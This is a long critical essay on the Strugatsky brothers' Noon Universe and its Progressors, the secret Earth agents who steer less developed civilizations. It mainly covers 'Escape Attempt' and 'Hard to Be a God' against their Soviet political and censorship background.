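# The Strugatsky Brothers' Progressors and the Ethics of Secretly Steering Another Civilization

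## The Strugatskys' future Earth and its secret agents

Progressors are secret agents in the science fiction of the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. They come from a 22nd-century Earth that is communist, rich and at peace. They live in disguise on less developed planets, most of them home to other humans, and try to speed up historical progress there and reduce the suffering it involves. Nobody on those planets has asked for them, and hardly anybody knows they are there. The brothers wrote about this situation repeatedly between 1962 and 1986, and their doubts about it grew.

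Arkady (1925–1991) trained as a military translator of Japanese and served in the army until 1955, mostly in the Far East, according to *Стругацкие, братья* in the Russian encyclopedia Krugosvet. He then worked as an editor in Moscow. Boris (1933–2012) was an astronomer at the Pulkovo observatory outside Leningrad. Their first joint novel came out in 1959, and over the next few years their books came to share a common future, which readers call the Noon Universe after the story collection "Noon: 22nd Century" (1962). Šindelář (2011), in *Братья Стругацкие*, a study of the Progressor theme by one of the brothers' Czech translators, counts fourteen stories and novels in the cycle. They are loosely connected. The hero of one may be mentioned in passing in another, and most of them make sense alone.

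### Life on communist Earth

On the Strugatskys' future Earth, technology has ended scarcity and most physical labour, and people have given up markets and money. In the story "Moby Dick" (1962), all ten billion people on Earth are communists, and they have had to find new aims because they already have abundance and beauty of body and soul.

The governing World Council is made up of eminent scientists, philosophers, historians and strategists, and 60% of its members are teachers or doctors. It deals with questions that concern the galaxy and leaves local business to smaller councils on each planet. Children go to boarding school at five or six, where specially chosen Teachers bring them up. Parents may refuse, though other people find this hard to understand. Examiners later recommend a profession for each young person based on a long medical and psychological examination, and a wrong recommendation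 is a serious offence. Earth therefore steers its own children closely, for their own good, including those it later sends to steer other civilizations.

The Russian novelist Yuri Nesterenko, whom Šindelář cites, calls this society fascist and points to its secret police, its suppression of dissidents and its bans on some research. "Fascist" is an odd word for a world where most people seem to do as they like, but Nesterenko is right about the secret police. In the later novels, a service called COMCON-2 watches over Earth's security, and its officers routinely lie to citizens.

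The cycle offers two accounts of why people leave such a place to meddle with others. The noble one comes from Leonid Gorbovsky, a veteran spaceman who appears in many of the books. Near the end of "The Time Wanderers" he describes the Progressors' work as a lament for Earth's past by people who cannot bear to watch their younger relatives repeat the same disasters. Šindelář draws a less flattering account from "The Inhabited Island". The gifted have science and art to occupy them, but a great many decent, well-fed people have little to do beyond minding machines. Some of the restless ones fly off to explore and reach inhabited planets as tourists, with only a tourist's understanding of them.

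In Šindelář's reconstruction, these amateur contacts went wrong often enough that the World Council restricted the flights and set up a profession with rules. The Council soon gave up on radical interventions. Instead, it was to push feudal and early capitalist societies constantly and unnoticed in the right direction, with as little bloodshed as possible, and gradually supply them with new technology.

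### The stages of history

"The right direction" had a definite meaning in Soviet Marxism, which taught that every society passes through the same stages in the same order: the primitive commune, slavery, feudalism, capitalism and communism. The philosopher Auguste Comte had promised laws of society as exact as the law of a falling stone. Šindelář observes that people in the Noon Universe believe they have found such laws. Historians there use the theory to forecast upheavals on other planets so that agents can prepare for them or prevent them.

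The theory also serves as a moral justification for every mission in the cycle. If a feudal kingdom will reach communism anyway, an agent who helps it along changes only how long that takes and how many people die in the meantime, without choosing anyone's future. If history has no fixed course, "speeding up" has no clear meaning, and the agent is choosing a future that the local people will have to live with.

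Šindelář thinks the theory is weaker than its users suppose. It is so broad that nearly any event fits, and whatever does not fit counts as an anomaly. He compares the Progressor to an astrologer who, when events prove him wrong, looks at the sky again and decides he missed an obvious sign. In "Hard to Be a God", the historians fail to foresee a fascist coup in the feudal kingdom of Arkanar and still believe the theory. Šindelář also raises a worse possibility, that only Earth is destined for communism. Progressors are badly placed to consider this, since they could hardly do their work without faith in the goal. This seems right, and it also matters for the secrecy. Progressors cannot discover their mistakes through a theory that explains away every surprise, and the people they steer cannot object to a plan they have never heard of.

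### The Thaw and the censor

This future seemed close to Soviet readers of the early 1960s. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted a programme that promised the material basis of communism by 1970 and communism itself by 1980. The Polish historian Dziuba (2025), in *Progresorzy. Kosmiczna ekspansja komunizmu w sowieckiej fantastyce naukowej*, ties the fortunes of Soviet science fiction to such promises.

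The background is the Thaw, the loosening of political and cultural control after Stalin's death in 1953. In February 1956 a party congress condemned Stalin's crimes, though not communism. Science fiction was marginal under Stalin, and in the 1940s a so-called theory of the limit confined it to inventions that engineers might produce within fifteen years. Ivan Yefremov's novel "Andromeda Nebula" (1957) depicted a happy communist humanity in the far future. Sergeev (2024), in *Homo novus в утопических проектах советских фантастов*, reads it as an answer to the spiritual needs of Thaw society. Officials liked the novel so much that they stopped holding the genre back, as long as new books resembled it. Three times as much science fiction came out in the decade from 1957 as in the previous fifteen years.

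The freedom had limits. In 1964 the authorities banished the poet Joseph Brodsky from Leningrad under a campaign against "social parasites", and Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev, who had set the date for communism. By the end of 1969 the party leadership had quietly dropped the date and was speaking of "real socialism", meaning the kind that already existed. Dziuba says that good Soviet science fiction then abandoned the theme of carrying communism to the stars. This is only half true of the Strugatskys. The missionary hope faded from their work, but they kept writing about missionaries, and the word "Progressor" first appeared in print a full decade after the change of doctrine.

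Censorship also makes the novels weaker evidence of what the brothers thought. Suvin (2022), in *On the Strugatsky Brothers*, warns that many of their titles appeared late or with compromise changes, and that some never appeared at all. "The Doomed City", begun in 1970, was not published until 1989. Three other works circulated for years in samizdat, the private copying of texts that the state would not publish. If a criticism is missing from the novels, that therefore proves little about whether the brothers held it. Arkady said in the mid-1980s that he had never doubted the ideals of communism, and Boris wrote in 1994, when he had nothing left to fear from a censor, that humanity had invented nothing more attractive. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the brothers as secret enemies of communism who wrote in code.

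### The novels of intervention

Seven works in the cycle turn on interference by one civilization in the life of another.

| First published | Title | Also known in English as | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | "Escape Attempt" | "An Attempt to Escape" | Saula, a despotism with something like concentration camps |
| 1964 | "Hard to Be a God" | | Arkanar, a feudal kingdom |
| 1969 | "The Inhabited Island" | "Prisoners of Power" | Saraksh, a planet damaged by war |
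| 1971 | "Space Mowgli" | "The Kid" | Ark, a nearly empty planet |
| 1974 | "The Kid from Hell" | | Giganda, where two powers are at war, and Earth |
| 1979–80 | "Beetle in the Anthill" | | Earth, where a Progressor has gone missing |
| 1985–86 | "The Time Wanderers" | "The Waves Extinguish the Wind" | Earth, which may have hidden helpers of its own |

Taran (2011), in *Уходящая Атлантида братьев Стругацких*, places the turning point at the first two, where the bright world of tomorrow faces a conflict with no ethical solution. Taran adds that the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko took "Hard to Be a God" on his first space flight. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris* similarly divides the brothers' work into phases, from an early optimism about exploration to the "even more sombre" novels that begin with "The Inhabited Island".

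In "Space Mowgli", unlike the other stories, Earth doesn't want to change how anyone lives. A dying sun threatens the people of the planet Panta. Earth plans to remake the plant and animal life of another planet, Ark, until it resembles Panta's, and then move the whole population there without their noticing. Few readers would object to saving a people from an exploding star, but the planners still prefer to do it secretly. They give up Ark when they discover that somebody already lives there.

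### Observers and Progressors

The word "Progressor" dates from "Beetle in the Anthill", which came out fifteen years after "Hard to Be a God", although some web pages wrongly trace it to the earlier book. Dziuba quotes the definition from "Beetle in the Anthill", where a Progressor is a person from Earth whose work aims to speed up the progress of backward humanoid civilizations. People commonly use the word for all of Earth's agents.

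The agents in "Hard to Be a God" have an older and narrower job. They are observers for the Institute of Experimental History. Anton, who lives in Arkanar as the nobleman Don Rumata, may record what happens and smuggle scholars and poets to safety, but he may not kill or take power. One of the book's epigraphs, included in the Bulgarian edition (Strugatsky and Strugatsky, *Трудно е да бъдеш бог*), is a Hemingway passage about an agent who must carry a weapon for the sake of authority but must not use it under any circumstances.

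In an interview that Šindelář quotes in a footnote, Boris Strugatsky insisted that Rumata was an observer who broke the laws of observers, and that the concept of a Progressor was not in use in Rumata's time. Šindelář still discusses Rumata as a case of Progressor work. That is reasonable in a discussion of interference in general, since a man who hides poets from the police is already interfering. It is less so in judging Rumata's guilt, because an observer who draws his sword in anger has disobeyed his orders, while a Progressor who helps to bring down a government may be following his.

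The two roles also belong to different periods of this future history. Maxim Kammerer, the young castaway of "The Inhabited Island", returns in middle age as a COMCON-2 officer and the narrator of "Beetle in the Anthill". In the Strugatskys' Russian text, *Жук в муравейнике* (2020 reprint), he says he was apparently one of the first Progressors, when the term existed only in theoretical papers. By the time he tells the story, there are numbered schools for Progressors.

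### How Earth makes an agent

A Progressor's work resembles a spy's. The agent enters the foreign society with a detailed false biography, called a legend, and lives by it every day. Only a handful of gifted local scientists and trusted politicians learn the truth. Because the agents are ordinary people from a gentle civilization, the planners also have to work out how far the agents' values and habits will clash with local ones, and then resolve those conflicts.

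They do this by what the brothers call psychological conditioning. None of the books describes the procedure in full, but Šindelář collects the hints. The trainers simulate situations the agent may face and drill the right reactions. They suppress the agent's natural disgust at coarseness and violence, and they instil the principles of the society where the agent will live. After the mission, the agent undergoes reconditioning, which is supposed to return the mind to its original state.

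The career of Lev Abalkin, the missing man in "Beetle in the Anthill", shows what a Progressor's work could involve. In his first independent posting, on Giganda, he started as a junior bookkeeper in a hunting-dog service and rose to be a duke's master of the hunt. On Saraksh he was an underground activist in one country and then entered another, the Island Empire, as a prisoner in a concentration camp. He became an interpreter for the camp's commandant, then a soldier, then a cipher clerk at a naval headquarters. His infiltration of the Empire took more than seven years. Between postings he attended retraining courses on the planet Pandora, where other Progressors go for reconditioning or to relax on the beach.

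Abalkin had never wanted to be a Progressor. His gift was for animals, and his old Teacher protested when a commission sent him to a Progressor school. His early success was with the golovans, an intelligent dog-like species on Saraksh. (Šindelář says that Earth interferes only with human societies and keeps to diplomacy with the rest, but Kammerer mentions a class of Progressors who work with species like this one.) Abalkin wrote to his superiors for years asking to go back to the golovans, but they used him among humans instead. Kammerer reads the letters and accepts that the profession needs something like military discipline, but he thinks Abalkin's treatment was disproportionate and takes his side. When Abalkin flees to Earth, he is close to a breakdown, and nobody has reconditioned him. Maya Glumova, who loved him when they were at school, weeps as she tells Kammerer that "they" made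 him a Progressor and sent him into a world where people betray and torture each other.

His case shows that Earth is willing to sacrifice one of its own citizens, against his stated wishes, for a plan he is not allowed to see. But the case has a secret behind it and is not typical, so it cannot show that conditioning always ruins people.

Other people on Earth admire Progressors but prefer to keep away from them. According to Kammerer, who dislikes them himself, a normal person on Earth regards every thinking being as a moral equal and cannot grasp that sometimes it is either them or me, with no time to work out who is right. A Progressor has learned to divide people into friends and strangers at once, and to act first and sort things out later. Kammerer believes that no conditioning can teach this, and that a person has to live through what he calls the twilight of morality and come back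 with some sickening memories.

The Strugatskys give him the blunt conclusion that either there are Progressors or Earth has no business in the affairs of other worlds. Šindelář compares the public's attitude to the way many people now feel about the police, whose work they think is necessary but would rather not see. He asks whether a society may set up institutions that inherently require some of its members to break its moral rules. He thinks the answer is easy to infer, but the brothers leave it to the reader.

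## "Escape Attempt": rescuers who do not understand what they see

"Escape Attempt" (1962) is the earliest and simplest of the intervention novels. The two young men who interfere are on holiday. They have good intentions and far better equipment than the locals, but no mission, disguise or theory of history.

The brothers came to the subject almost by accident. Boris Strugatsky recalled that they had written about twenty pages of a different story when the work turned dull and heavy, and they no longer knew why they were writing it. One of them (he forgot which) suggested turning a character, a psychologist, into a visitor from the past. They explained his arrival in the 22nd century only by saying that he was sick of his own time and ran away. In *Преобразование идеологических парадигм в творчестве братьев Стругацких*, a dissertation on how the brothers' ideology changed, Kozlov (2024)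 thinks they had run out of conflict, because a perfect world gives its inhabitants little to fight about. Both brothers later said that the "real Strugatskys" began with *Escape Attempt*.

### A labour camp taken for a disaster

Anton is a space pilot and Vadim is a linguist. They are about to leave on a hunting trip when a stranger called Saul Repnin, who says he is a historian, talks them into flying to an unexplored planet instead. He seems to want to stay there. They pick an uncharted one and name it Saula after him.

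Saula turns out to be inhabited. According to TV Tropes' *Escape Attempt*, a fan-written guide, the travellers find several young people frozen to death and conclude that a catastrophe has struck recently. Earth forbids amateurs to contact unknown civilizations, but Anton and Vadim decide to ignore the rule and help the survivors.

The decision is reasonable given their mistaken belief that there has been a catastrophe. Few people would tell a passing stranger to apply for a permit before digging someone out of a collapsed house. The people they want to rescue are freezing because others keep them in the snow dressed in sackcloth. By torchlight in one hut, Vadim sees dozens of emaciated people asleep on the bare earth and on top of one another.

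The camp exists because of a highway, several lanes wide, that comes out of one pit in the ground and disappears into another. Vehicles of unknown purpose move along it without stopping. The highway belongs to the Wanderers, a civilization far ahead of Earth's. Guards in warm furs, armed with spears, force the prisoners to fiddle with the controls of the passing vehicles in the hope of learning how they work. Husmann's Durham thesis on the brothers' science fiction describes the method as trial and error. Prisoners stick their heads into openings or reach into running engines, and many of them die.

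Advanced technology has therefore already reached people on Saula who do not understand it. The Wanderers may have intended nothing for the locals, or not even noticed them, but the local rulers responded to the machines by feeding prisoners into them. This gives reason to doubt the plan Vadim and Anton soon form, which is to improve the planet by sending more machines.

### The attack on the convoy

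Once the three travellers realise they are looking at prisoners and guards, they attack a convoy and try to free the prisoners. Anton and Vadim grew up in a world without violence and find this hard, and Anton says they will all be very ashamed afterwards. Saul tells them to stop being embarrassed, because good has to be more active than evil or everything will come to a halt.

The prisoners then try to kill their rescuers and protect the guards. Kozlov says that this is how their world works, and that they act in their masters' interests as a matter of course. That may be right, but the scene also allows for a less depressing reading. A prisoner in a frozen desert has nowhere to run, and he can expect to be punished for an attack on his guards once the attackers have gone. The rescuers could hardly reassure him, because they misunderstood even the tone of the local language, in which a harsh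 command sounds to Earth ears like a humble plea. The prisoners might have fought for their guards out of loyalty, fear or confusion, and the rescuers could not tell which.

They have more success with a captured guard named Haira, though menace works better on him than politeness. When Saul takes over the questioning, his body language is so unambiguous that Haira quickly learns to recognize an Earthman's orders.

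Some of the prisoners are thieves and murderers, and others are there because they "wished for strange things", but all are serving life in the camp. Kozlov takes the wishers to be the planet's intelligentsia, its inventors, poets, philosophers and wandering preachers. The machines are also sacred, or nearly so. The ruler's official title includes the claim that he will live until the machines disappear.

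This interrogation is the most successful thing the travellers try on Saula, though it produces only information. It should have come first, because by the time they learn who the prisoners are and what the camp is for, they have already fought a battle based on a guess.

### Saul's argument

Vadim and Anton take the news cheerfully. They agree that putting the planet in order will take some work, but they see it as a matter of supplying volunteers, equipment, schools, hospitals and plenty of food. Their own world has abundance, and they assume that abundance made it good.

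Saul thinks this is nonsense. He tells them that communism is first of all an idea, that people paid for it in blood, and that nobody can teach it in five years with practical demonstrations. If Earth pours wealth onto people who have been slaves for generations, he expects that either Earth's colony will end up looking after fat idlers who have no reason to do anything, or some energetic scoundrel will seize Earth's vehicles and weapons, throw the benefactors off the planet and keep the wealth for himself. In the second case, history will go on as it would have anyway.

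He then points at Haira, whom he calls an ordinary simple lad, and says that this is the person they would have to fight, first when he carries a spear, then a musket, and then a German submachine gun, with a helmet on his head. The real struggle would begin only when Haira threw the gun away and crawled in the mud before them, because they would have to pick him up, wash him and make him into somebody who could live in their kind of world.

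Saul thinks the effort would take several centuries and a great many lives, and would mean a long war against the people it is supposed to benefit. Volunteers and hospitals would not shorten it much. Kozlov sums this up by saying that nobody can give another people its history, and that the inhabitants of Saula must overcome the Middle Ages in their own heads.

The weakest part of Saul's argument is the claim that people must earn communism by suffering. Vadim and Anton never suffered for it; they were born into it, and careful Teachers brought them up to fit. If decent people can inherit a good society from their ancestors, it isn't obvious why they could not receive one from strangers. Saul could answer that children grow up inside the institutions they inherit, while Haira is already an adult with a spear and a place in the hierarchy. That difference affects how long changing his society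 would take and where to start, but it doesn't show that the change is impossible.

The prediction about the scoundrel seems much stronger given the mechanisms already visible on Saula, where the people in charge have built a camp around the most advanced objects on the planet.

### The shots at the machines

Saul does not follow his own advice to leave history alone. He fires a scorcher, a powerful hand weapon, at the column of machines that has been killing the prisoners. The machines easily resume their orderly movement.

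Afterwards he apologizes. He says that he has done something stupid and they may scold him for it, but that any work on this planet will have to begin with something like it. He tells them to remember to start with "what sows doubt".

Kozlov considers this the key line of the book. It was unusual for young Soviet readers, whose schools taught that the truth had already been found. The line also partly explains the shooting. If a ruler's authority rests on machines that run for ever, stopping them in public would damage him more than killing a few guards. But the machines kept running. Anyone watching from the roadside would have seen them survive an attack by strangers with terrible weapons, and would have had more reason to think them eternal.

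Sowing doubt, though, is quite a different policy from providing food and hospitals. It requires few people and little equipment, and it relies on the locals to think for themselves. The obvious allies are the prisoners who wished for strange things. Kozlov sees them as direct forerunners of the scholars and poets whom Earth's observers protect in "Hard to Be a God", under much stricter rules than any that bind Anton and Vadim.

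### The man from the camp

When the friends get back to Earth, Saul has vanished. The last chapter reveals that he was a Soviet soldier held in a Nazi concentration camp. He had fled from the camp to the 22nd century, but he went back and died there trying to escape. In Kozlov's reading, Saul decides that the good future has no room for deserters from the past, and that it might never arrive if people like him stop fighting for it in their own time.

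Saul understands Saula so much faster than his companions because he has been a prisoner himself. Vadim looks at the guards and thinks of them as stupid, ignorant people at whom nobody could be seriously angry. The thought is kind but condescending, and he can think this way because no such person has ever had power over him. Saul regrets that one cannot destroy all stupidity and cruelty at once without also destroying human beings. Suvin calls the story the first full conflict in the brothers' work between utopian innocence and the experience of the twentieth century, though he also finds its hero and planet poorly motivated, more so than Mark Twain's Yankee at King Arthur's court.

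Saul's past lets him speak with authority about what a camp is and what sort of men guard it. He has less authority on what would happen if a rich and patient civilization spent fifty years on Saula, since nobody in his century had seen anything like that. His experience also doesn't make him more effective than his naive companions. He joins their failed attack on the convoy, and his later attack on the machines fails too.

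In the first version, Saul escaped from a Stalinist camp in Kolyma, in the far north-east of the Soviet Union. The publisher, Molodaya Gvardiya, made the brothers change it to a Nazi camp. Swarthmore College's *Strugatskys and Escape Attempt*, a reading guide for students, notes that the English translation also follows a censored text. Changing the camp makes Saul's argument that "communism must be earned" much less uncomfortable. A prisoner of the Nazis who tells young communists that people shed blood for their ideal is a hero of the struggle, whereas a prisoner from Kolyma who says the same thing has suffered at the hands of people who claimed to be building that ideal.

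Even the censored version was bold. The brothers finished it before Alexander Solzhenitsyn's "One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich" brought the Soviet camps into print in November 1962. Soviet public discussion also avoided the fact that the Nazis had murdered Jews for being Jews. Kozlov takes Saul, who has a Hebrew name, to be Jewish, and cites the scholar Marat Grinberg, who credits the brothers with bringing the Holocaust into Soviet literature under the cover of science fiction.

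### Ability and right

Šindelář identifies "Escape Attempt" as the book in which the brothers first raise the basic moral question of whether any group of people, however good its technology and humane its intentions, has the right to influence the development of a whole civilization. He also asks whether the members of that civilization would remain people or turn into puppets.

Most of what Saul says is about whether the plan would work. A critic could accept all of it and still believe that Earth would have every right to remake Saula if it found a method that did work. Saul comes closest to addressing that right when he says that history is humanity itself, and that nobody can break the spine of one without breaking the spine of the other. He seems to mean that a people is partly made of what it has gone through and worked out for itself. On this view, outsiders who replaced all of that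 within a few years would be replacing the people they found rather than helping them.

This argument has some merit, but a prisoner with his arm inside a running engine might not accept it as a reason to leave him there. It also applies only to the grand plan, not to flying some of the freezing prisoners to safety, which would leave Saula's history more or less unchanged.

Husmann draws the broader lesson that outside interference in a society's historical struggle is futile and that change is up to the individuals within it. The plot is weak evidence for this, since it shows only three amateurs who make one short visit, misread the situation and lose their tempers. The large programme that Vadim and Anton have in mind never begins, so the case against it depends entirely on whether Saul's reasoning is good.

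### The critics' complaint

Some Soviet critics objected that the communists in the book are powerless when faced with fascism and unwilling to interfere. The first half of this is fair, since Anton and Vadim free nobody and go home leaving the camp as they found it. Readers who had learned that communists defeated fascism in 1945, and that history was on their side, must have found this an odd way to portray the people of the future.

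The two friends are, if anything, too willing to help, so the charge of unwillingness is wrong. They break Earth's law to help, overcome a lifelong aversion to violence, and would happily reorganize the entire planet. The Soviet soldier, the only character who has fought fascists, urges caution because he better understands what the fight involves.

The complaint reflected a disagreement about the purpose of books for young people. In April 1962 Arkady answered his mother, who had criticized the brothers' latest story. He conceded that none of their works was any good if the task was to issue a call to youth, but he wrote that their task was to make young people use their brains. Others had been calling and directing his own generation all its life, he argued, with no visible result, because people thought in straight lines, either forward or back. The dispute went on in the newspapers for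 years. When the writer Vladimir Nemtsov attacked the brothers' work in Izvestia in January 1966, Ivan Yefremov, the author of "Andromeda Nebula", published a reply within ten days.

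## "Hard to Be a God": an observer forbidden to kill

"Hard to Be a God" (1964) grew out of "Escape Attempt", which briefly mentions a spy from Earth on another planet. The brothers thought such a man would suit a cheerful adventure story in the manner of "The Three Musketeers". They first called the story "Seventh Heaven" and then "The Observer".

Politics changed the tone of the book. In December 1962 Khrushchev visited an art exhibition at the Manege, a hall next to the Kremlin, and raged in public at the modern artists. A campaign against abstract art followed. At a writers' meeting in March 1963 the argument spread to science fiction, and one story was accused of supporting fascism. In a passage quoted by Gerhard (2018) in *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel*, the brothers later recalled realizing in those months that enemies of culture were running the country.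 To such people, they explained, communism meant a society where everybody carries out the Party's instructions quickly and with pleasure.

Boris Strugatsky recalled that he and his brother then turned the adventure into a story about the fate of educated people in a medieval twilight. They finished it in June 1963. Much of the musketeer book survived, and the hero still fights duels, jumps off balconies and gets drunk with an enormous baron. The brothers named their villain Don Rebia, an anagram of Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police. Ivan Yefremov told them this was too obvious, so they shortened it to Don Reba. The censors raised no objections, but after publication some fellow writers accused the book of abstractionism, surrealism and pornography.

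### What an observer may do

Anton, who shares a first name with the pilot of "Escape Attempt", is in his sixth year in Arkanar as the rich and quarrelsome Don Rumata. About 250 people from Earth live in disguise on the planet's nine continents. The green stone in the gold band on Rumata's forehead is a transmitter lens. Historians on Earth see and hear everything he does, so he has to look at things he would rather avoid. He takes the band off for Kira, the young woman he loves, and tells her it is the eye of God.

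The most experienced observers, who arrived 22 years earlier, were forbidden to intervene at all, even if a crowd was trampling a great doctor to death. By Rumata's time the Institute has relaxed the ban. He may hide scholars, lie, bribe officials and smuggle people abroad, but he may not kill, take power or hand over Earth's technology. The Institute calls the task of improving a society within such limits the Problem of Bloodless Influence.

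Rumata's main tool is gold, which he makes out of sawdust with a machine hidden in a forest hut. In one day he bribes the head of a school for future officials to take on two hunted scholars as teachers, then learns that one of them has had a rib broken in a tavern brawl. He also leaves a purse with Vaga the Wheel, who runs the kingdom's organized crime, and asks for first choice of any scholars Vaga's men catch. Vaga plans to sell some fugitives' heads to the crown and charge others for a hiding place, though he may later sell them too. Rumata's money probably saves a few lives, but it also makes hunting scholars more profitable.

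The owner of the hut, a drunken monk and born inventor called Father Kabani, shows why the ban on technology makes sense. He devised barbed wire to keep wolves away from cattle, and Don Reba used it to fence convicts into the mines. Torturers in the Merry Tower, the royal prison, use his meat grinder. He invented a "burning water" for lighting damp firewood, found that people could drink it, and decided to drink it all himself. Kabani made these things without help from Earth, and anything Earth gave to Arkanar would end up with the same people.

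Rumata himself has modest success introducing civilized habits. He once dabbed his lips with an embroidered handkerchief at a ball, and within a month the guardsmen were trailing whole bedsheets over their arms.

### Three colleagues who broke the rules

The observers all know what can happen when one of them loses patience. Ten years before the main events, Stefan Orlovsky commanded a company of imperial crossbowmen. During the public torture of eighteen women accused of witchcraft, he ordered his men to shoot the executioners. He cut down a judge and two bailiffs himself before the palace guard ran him through with spears. As he died, he shouted to the crowd that they were human beings and should fight, but hardly anyone heard him over the crowd's calls to burn the women.

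At about the same time, Karl Rosenblum (Rosenberg in the Bulgarian edition), a leading authority on the peasant wars of Germany and France, was living as a wool merchant on the other side of the planet. He raised a peasant revolt, took two cities by storm, and was shot in the back of the head with an arrow while trying to stop the looting. He was still alive when a helicopter reached him, but he could no longer speak. He looked at his rescuers with guilt and surprise while tears ran down his face.

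Jeremy Tafnat, a specialist in the history of land reform, was the confidant of a local tyrant. Shortly before Rumata arrived, Tafnat seized the throne and spent two months trying to introduce a golden age. He ignored furious messages from Earth and survived eight attempts on his life before an emergency team from the Institute kidnapped him and took him by submarine to a base near the South Pole.

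The deaths of Orlovsky and Rosenblum support the ban fairly well. Orlovsky, one man with a sword, could not stop an execution that the crowd wanted, and Rosenblum could not control a peasant war despite knowing more about them than almost anyone alive. Tafnat's case is much weaker evidence on whether power can do good, because his own colleagues removed him. Two months is too short to judge his land reform, although eight assassination attempts in that time suggest that it was not going smoothly.

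### The theory and the grey companies

The observers rely on the basis theory of feudalism, which historians on Earth worked out in quiet offices and at dusty excavations. Rumata calls the theory a flawless weapon and says it is only a pity that Don Reba has never heard of it. When the brothers mocked this kind of scholarship, Soviet study of the Middle Ages was at what the historian Aron Gurevich called its "acme". Bayazitova (2025), in *Роман А.Н. и Б.Н. Стругацких «Трудно быть богом»*, argues that the brothers absorbed ideas current among its scholars.

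Reba emerged from the palace chancellery three years before the story begins, and the previous first minister was soon executed. Reba started a war and lost it, wrecked the economy, closed the ministries of education and welfare, and set up a Ministry for the Defence of the Crown. A year before the story begins, he organized the grey companies, a militia of shopkeepers' and craftsmen's sons armed with butchers' axes. Any tavern keeper may now beat a man to death for knowing how to read. The greys hang fugitive scholars along the roads, naked and upside down. They burned the observatory in an "accidental fire" and wrecked the shops that sold and lent books.

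Rumata sees this as fascism, but the theory doesn't allow for fascism in a feudal kingdom. Since the 1930s, Soviet doctrine had treated fascism as an instrument of big capital in crisis, and Arkanar has no big capital. EBSCO's *Hard to Be a God by Boris Strugatsky* describes the kingdom as about to shift directly from feudalism to fascism, which skips the capitalist stage.

Rumata's colleagues use orthodox theory to explain everything he reports. Don Kondor, the senior observer in the region, takes Reba for a local Cardinal Richelieu, a shrewd minister who defends the monarchy against unruly barons. He warns Rumata that muddled terms have dangerous consequences. Rumata's old school friend Pashka, who serves a neighbouring duke as the chamberlain Don Gug, easily proves from the history of two planets that the greys are an ordinary movement of townspeople against the nobility. Everything Kondor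 has seen in fifteen years on the planet fits the theory, so he puts Rumata's reports down to nerves. Rumata can see in Kondor's eyes that the older man is ready to send him back to Earth for treatment.

Rumata notices more than the others, but he is wrong about what will happen next. He reasons that Hitler had the monopolies behind him and Reba has nobody, so the stormtroopers will eventually destroy Reba. The real danger is the Holy Order, an army of monks, and Rumata has several hints of it. He tells Kondor that Arkanar will soon have no literate people left, just like the Order's territory after an earlier massacre. A school head he bribes is writing a proposal for a new state on the Order's model, and Rumata jokes about it. During a night of drinking, he sees ranks of hooded soldiers in black outside the same school and briefly wonders when the church started meddling in politics. He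 is looking for a repeat of the German 1930s, and the monks do not fit that pattern either.

### The argument in the hut

The three observers meet at night in Kabani's hut. A physician named Budach has disappeared on his way through Arkanar, and Rumata promises to find him. But Rumata wants to talk about the rules. He argues that they amount to "scientifically grounded inaction" under the conditions in Arkanar, where people are dying every hour while the Institute waits and plans.

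Kondor answers that Rumata has no constructive proposal, and Rumata admits it. Kondor adds that history takes its own course on thousands of planets that Earth has never reached. Rumata objects that they have reached this one. Kondor agrees, but says they came to help its people, not to satisfy their own righteous anger. He says that historians measure time in centuries, and that none of the observers will live to see results because they are still preparing the soil and have not begun to sow.

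Kondor worries largely about the observers themselves. He has felt the same impotence and self-disgust, and he has seen weaker colleagues go mad from these feelings. It took him fifteen years to decide that the worst danger is letting one's soul become coarse. He no longer dreams of Earth, and when he once found a photograph of a woman among his papers, he could not remember for a long time who she was. He says that in each observer a noble scoundrel is fighting a communard, a citizen of communist Earth, and that everything around the observers helps the scoundrel.

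Kondor has a strong case. He does not deny that terrible things are happening, but he asks what Rumata would do about them. The next day Rumata reaches Kondor's conclusion on his own. That morning he recites Hamlet's soliloquy, in his own translation, to Father Gauk, a gentle shopkeeper and poet. A few hours later he finds that the greys have hanged Gauk in a doorway across the street. He imagines killing Reba and concludes that the Institute is right. Vaga's ten thousand cutthroats would surface, barbarians would come down from the mountains, and Rumata's own supporters would fight one another for power until someone poisoned him or shot him in the back. His replacement from Earth would find an empty, burnt country and have to begin again.

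The best argument for Rumata's position is that gradual preparation over centuries is sensible if the kingdom will still have doctors and teachers in ten years, but Reba is getting rid of the people this plan depends on. Rumata can be right about the danger without knowing how to stop it. He first wants his colleagues to believe him, because 250 people with Earth's resources might think of something that one exhausted man cannot. Kondor promises to come and look for himself, and asks Rumata to avoid excesses in the meantime.

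After the coup Kondor changes his mind completely. He says they should have killed, kidnapped or locked up Reba, and that Rumata was wrong to consult two fools who understood nothing. The admission is generous, but Kondor does not explain how they would have avoided the chaos that Rumata foresaw at Gauk's body. By then a well-armed religious order was also waiting to move in.

### Don Rumata takes over from Anton

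The psychological conditioning meant to prepare observers for this life wears off like a suntan, Rumata reflects, and they have to keep renewing it. He tells himself to clench his teeth and remember that he is a god in disguise, that these people know not what they do, and that almost none of them are to blame. His love of humanity seemed bottomless on Earth, but in Arkanar he suspects that he only ever loved people like himself, and he catches himself asking whether the locals are people at all. Then he thinks of Kira, Budach or his friend Baron Pampa and feels ashamed, though he notes that the shame doesn't help.

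The observer acquires the reflexes of the nobleman he impersonates. He discovers that a pickpocket has robbed him, and sees two stormtroopers laughing at him. As an employee of the Institute he ought to shrug this off, but he reacts as Don Rumata and goes for them in such a rage that they run. He realises only afterwards that he would have killed both of them for laughing. This frightens him as much as his first attack of malaria, when he had never been ill before and discovered that something in his body had stopped obeying him.

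That evening he visits Doña Okana, Reba's mistress, who knows a lot and wants to sleep with him. He leaves the transmitter in a drawer, tells himself that dirt is better than blood, and puts on a white feather, the sign of passionate love. As he unbolts the front door, he realizes that Okana is doomed if Reba finds out. He decides that it is too late to turn back, though he still could. All her guests see the feather, and so does an old nurse whom Reba has placed in the house. In the bedroom, Rumata cannot go through with it, and he escapes through a window without learning anything. Before the night is over, Reba has Okana arrested as a spy, and she dies after torture.

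The Institute forbids an observer to kill, but it lets him put a woman's life at risk to gather palace gossip. Rumata could have stayed at home. Once he had humiliated her in front of witnesses, he could have tried to get her out of the city, as he does for scholars. She was a stupid and rather unpleasant courtier, and the idea doesn't seem to have occurred to him.

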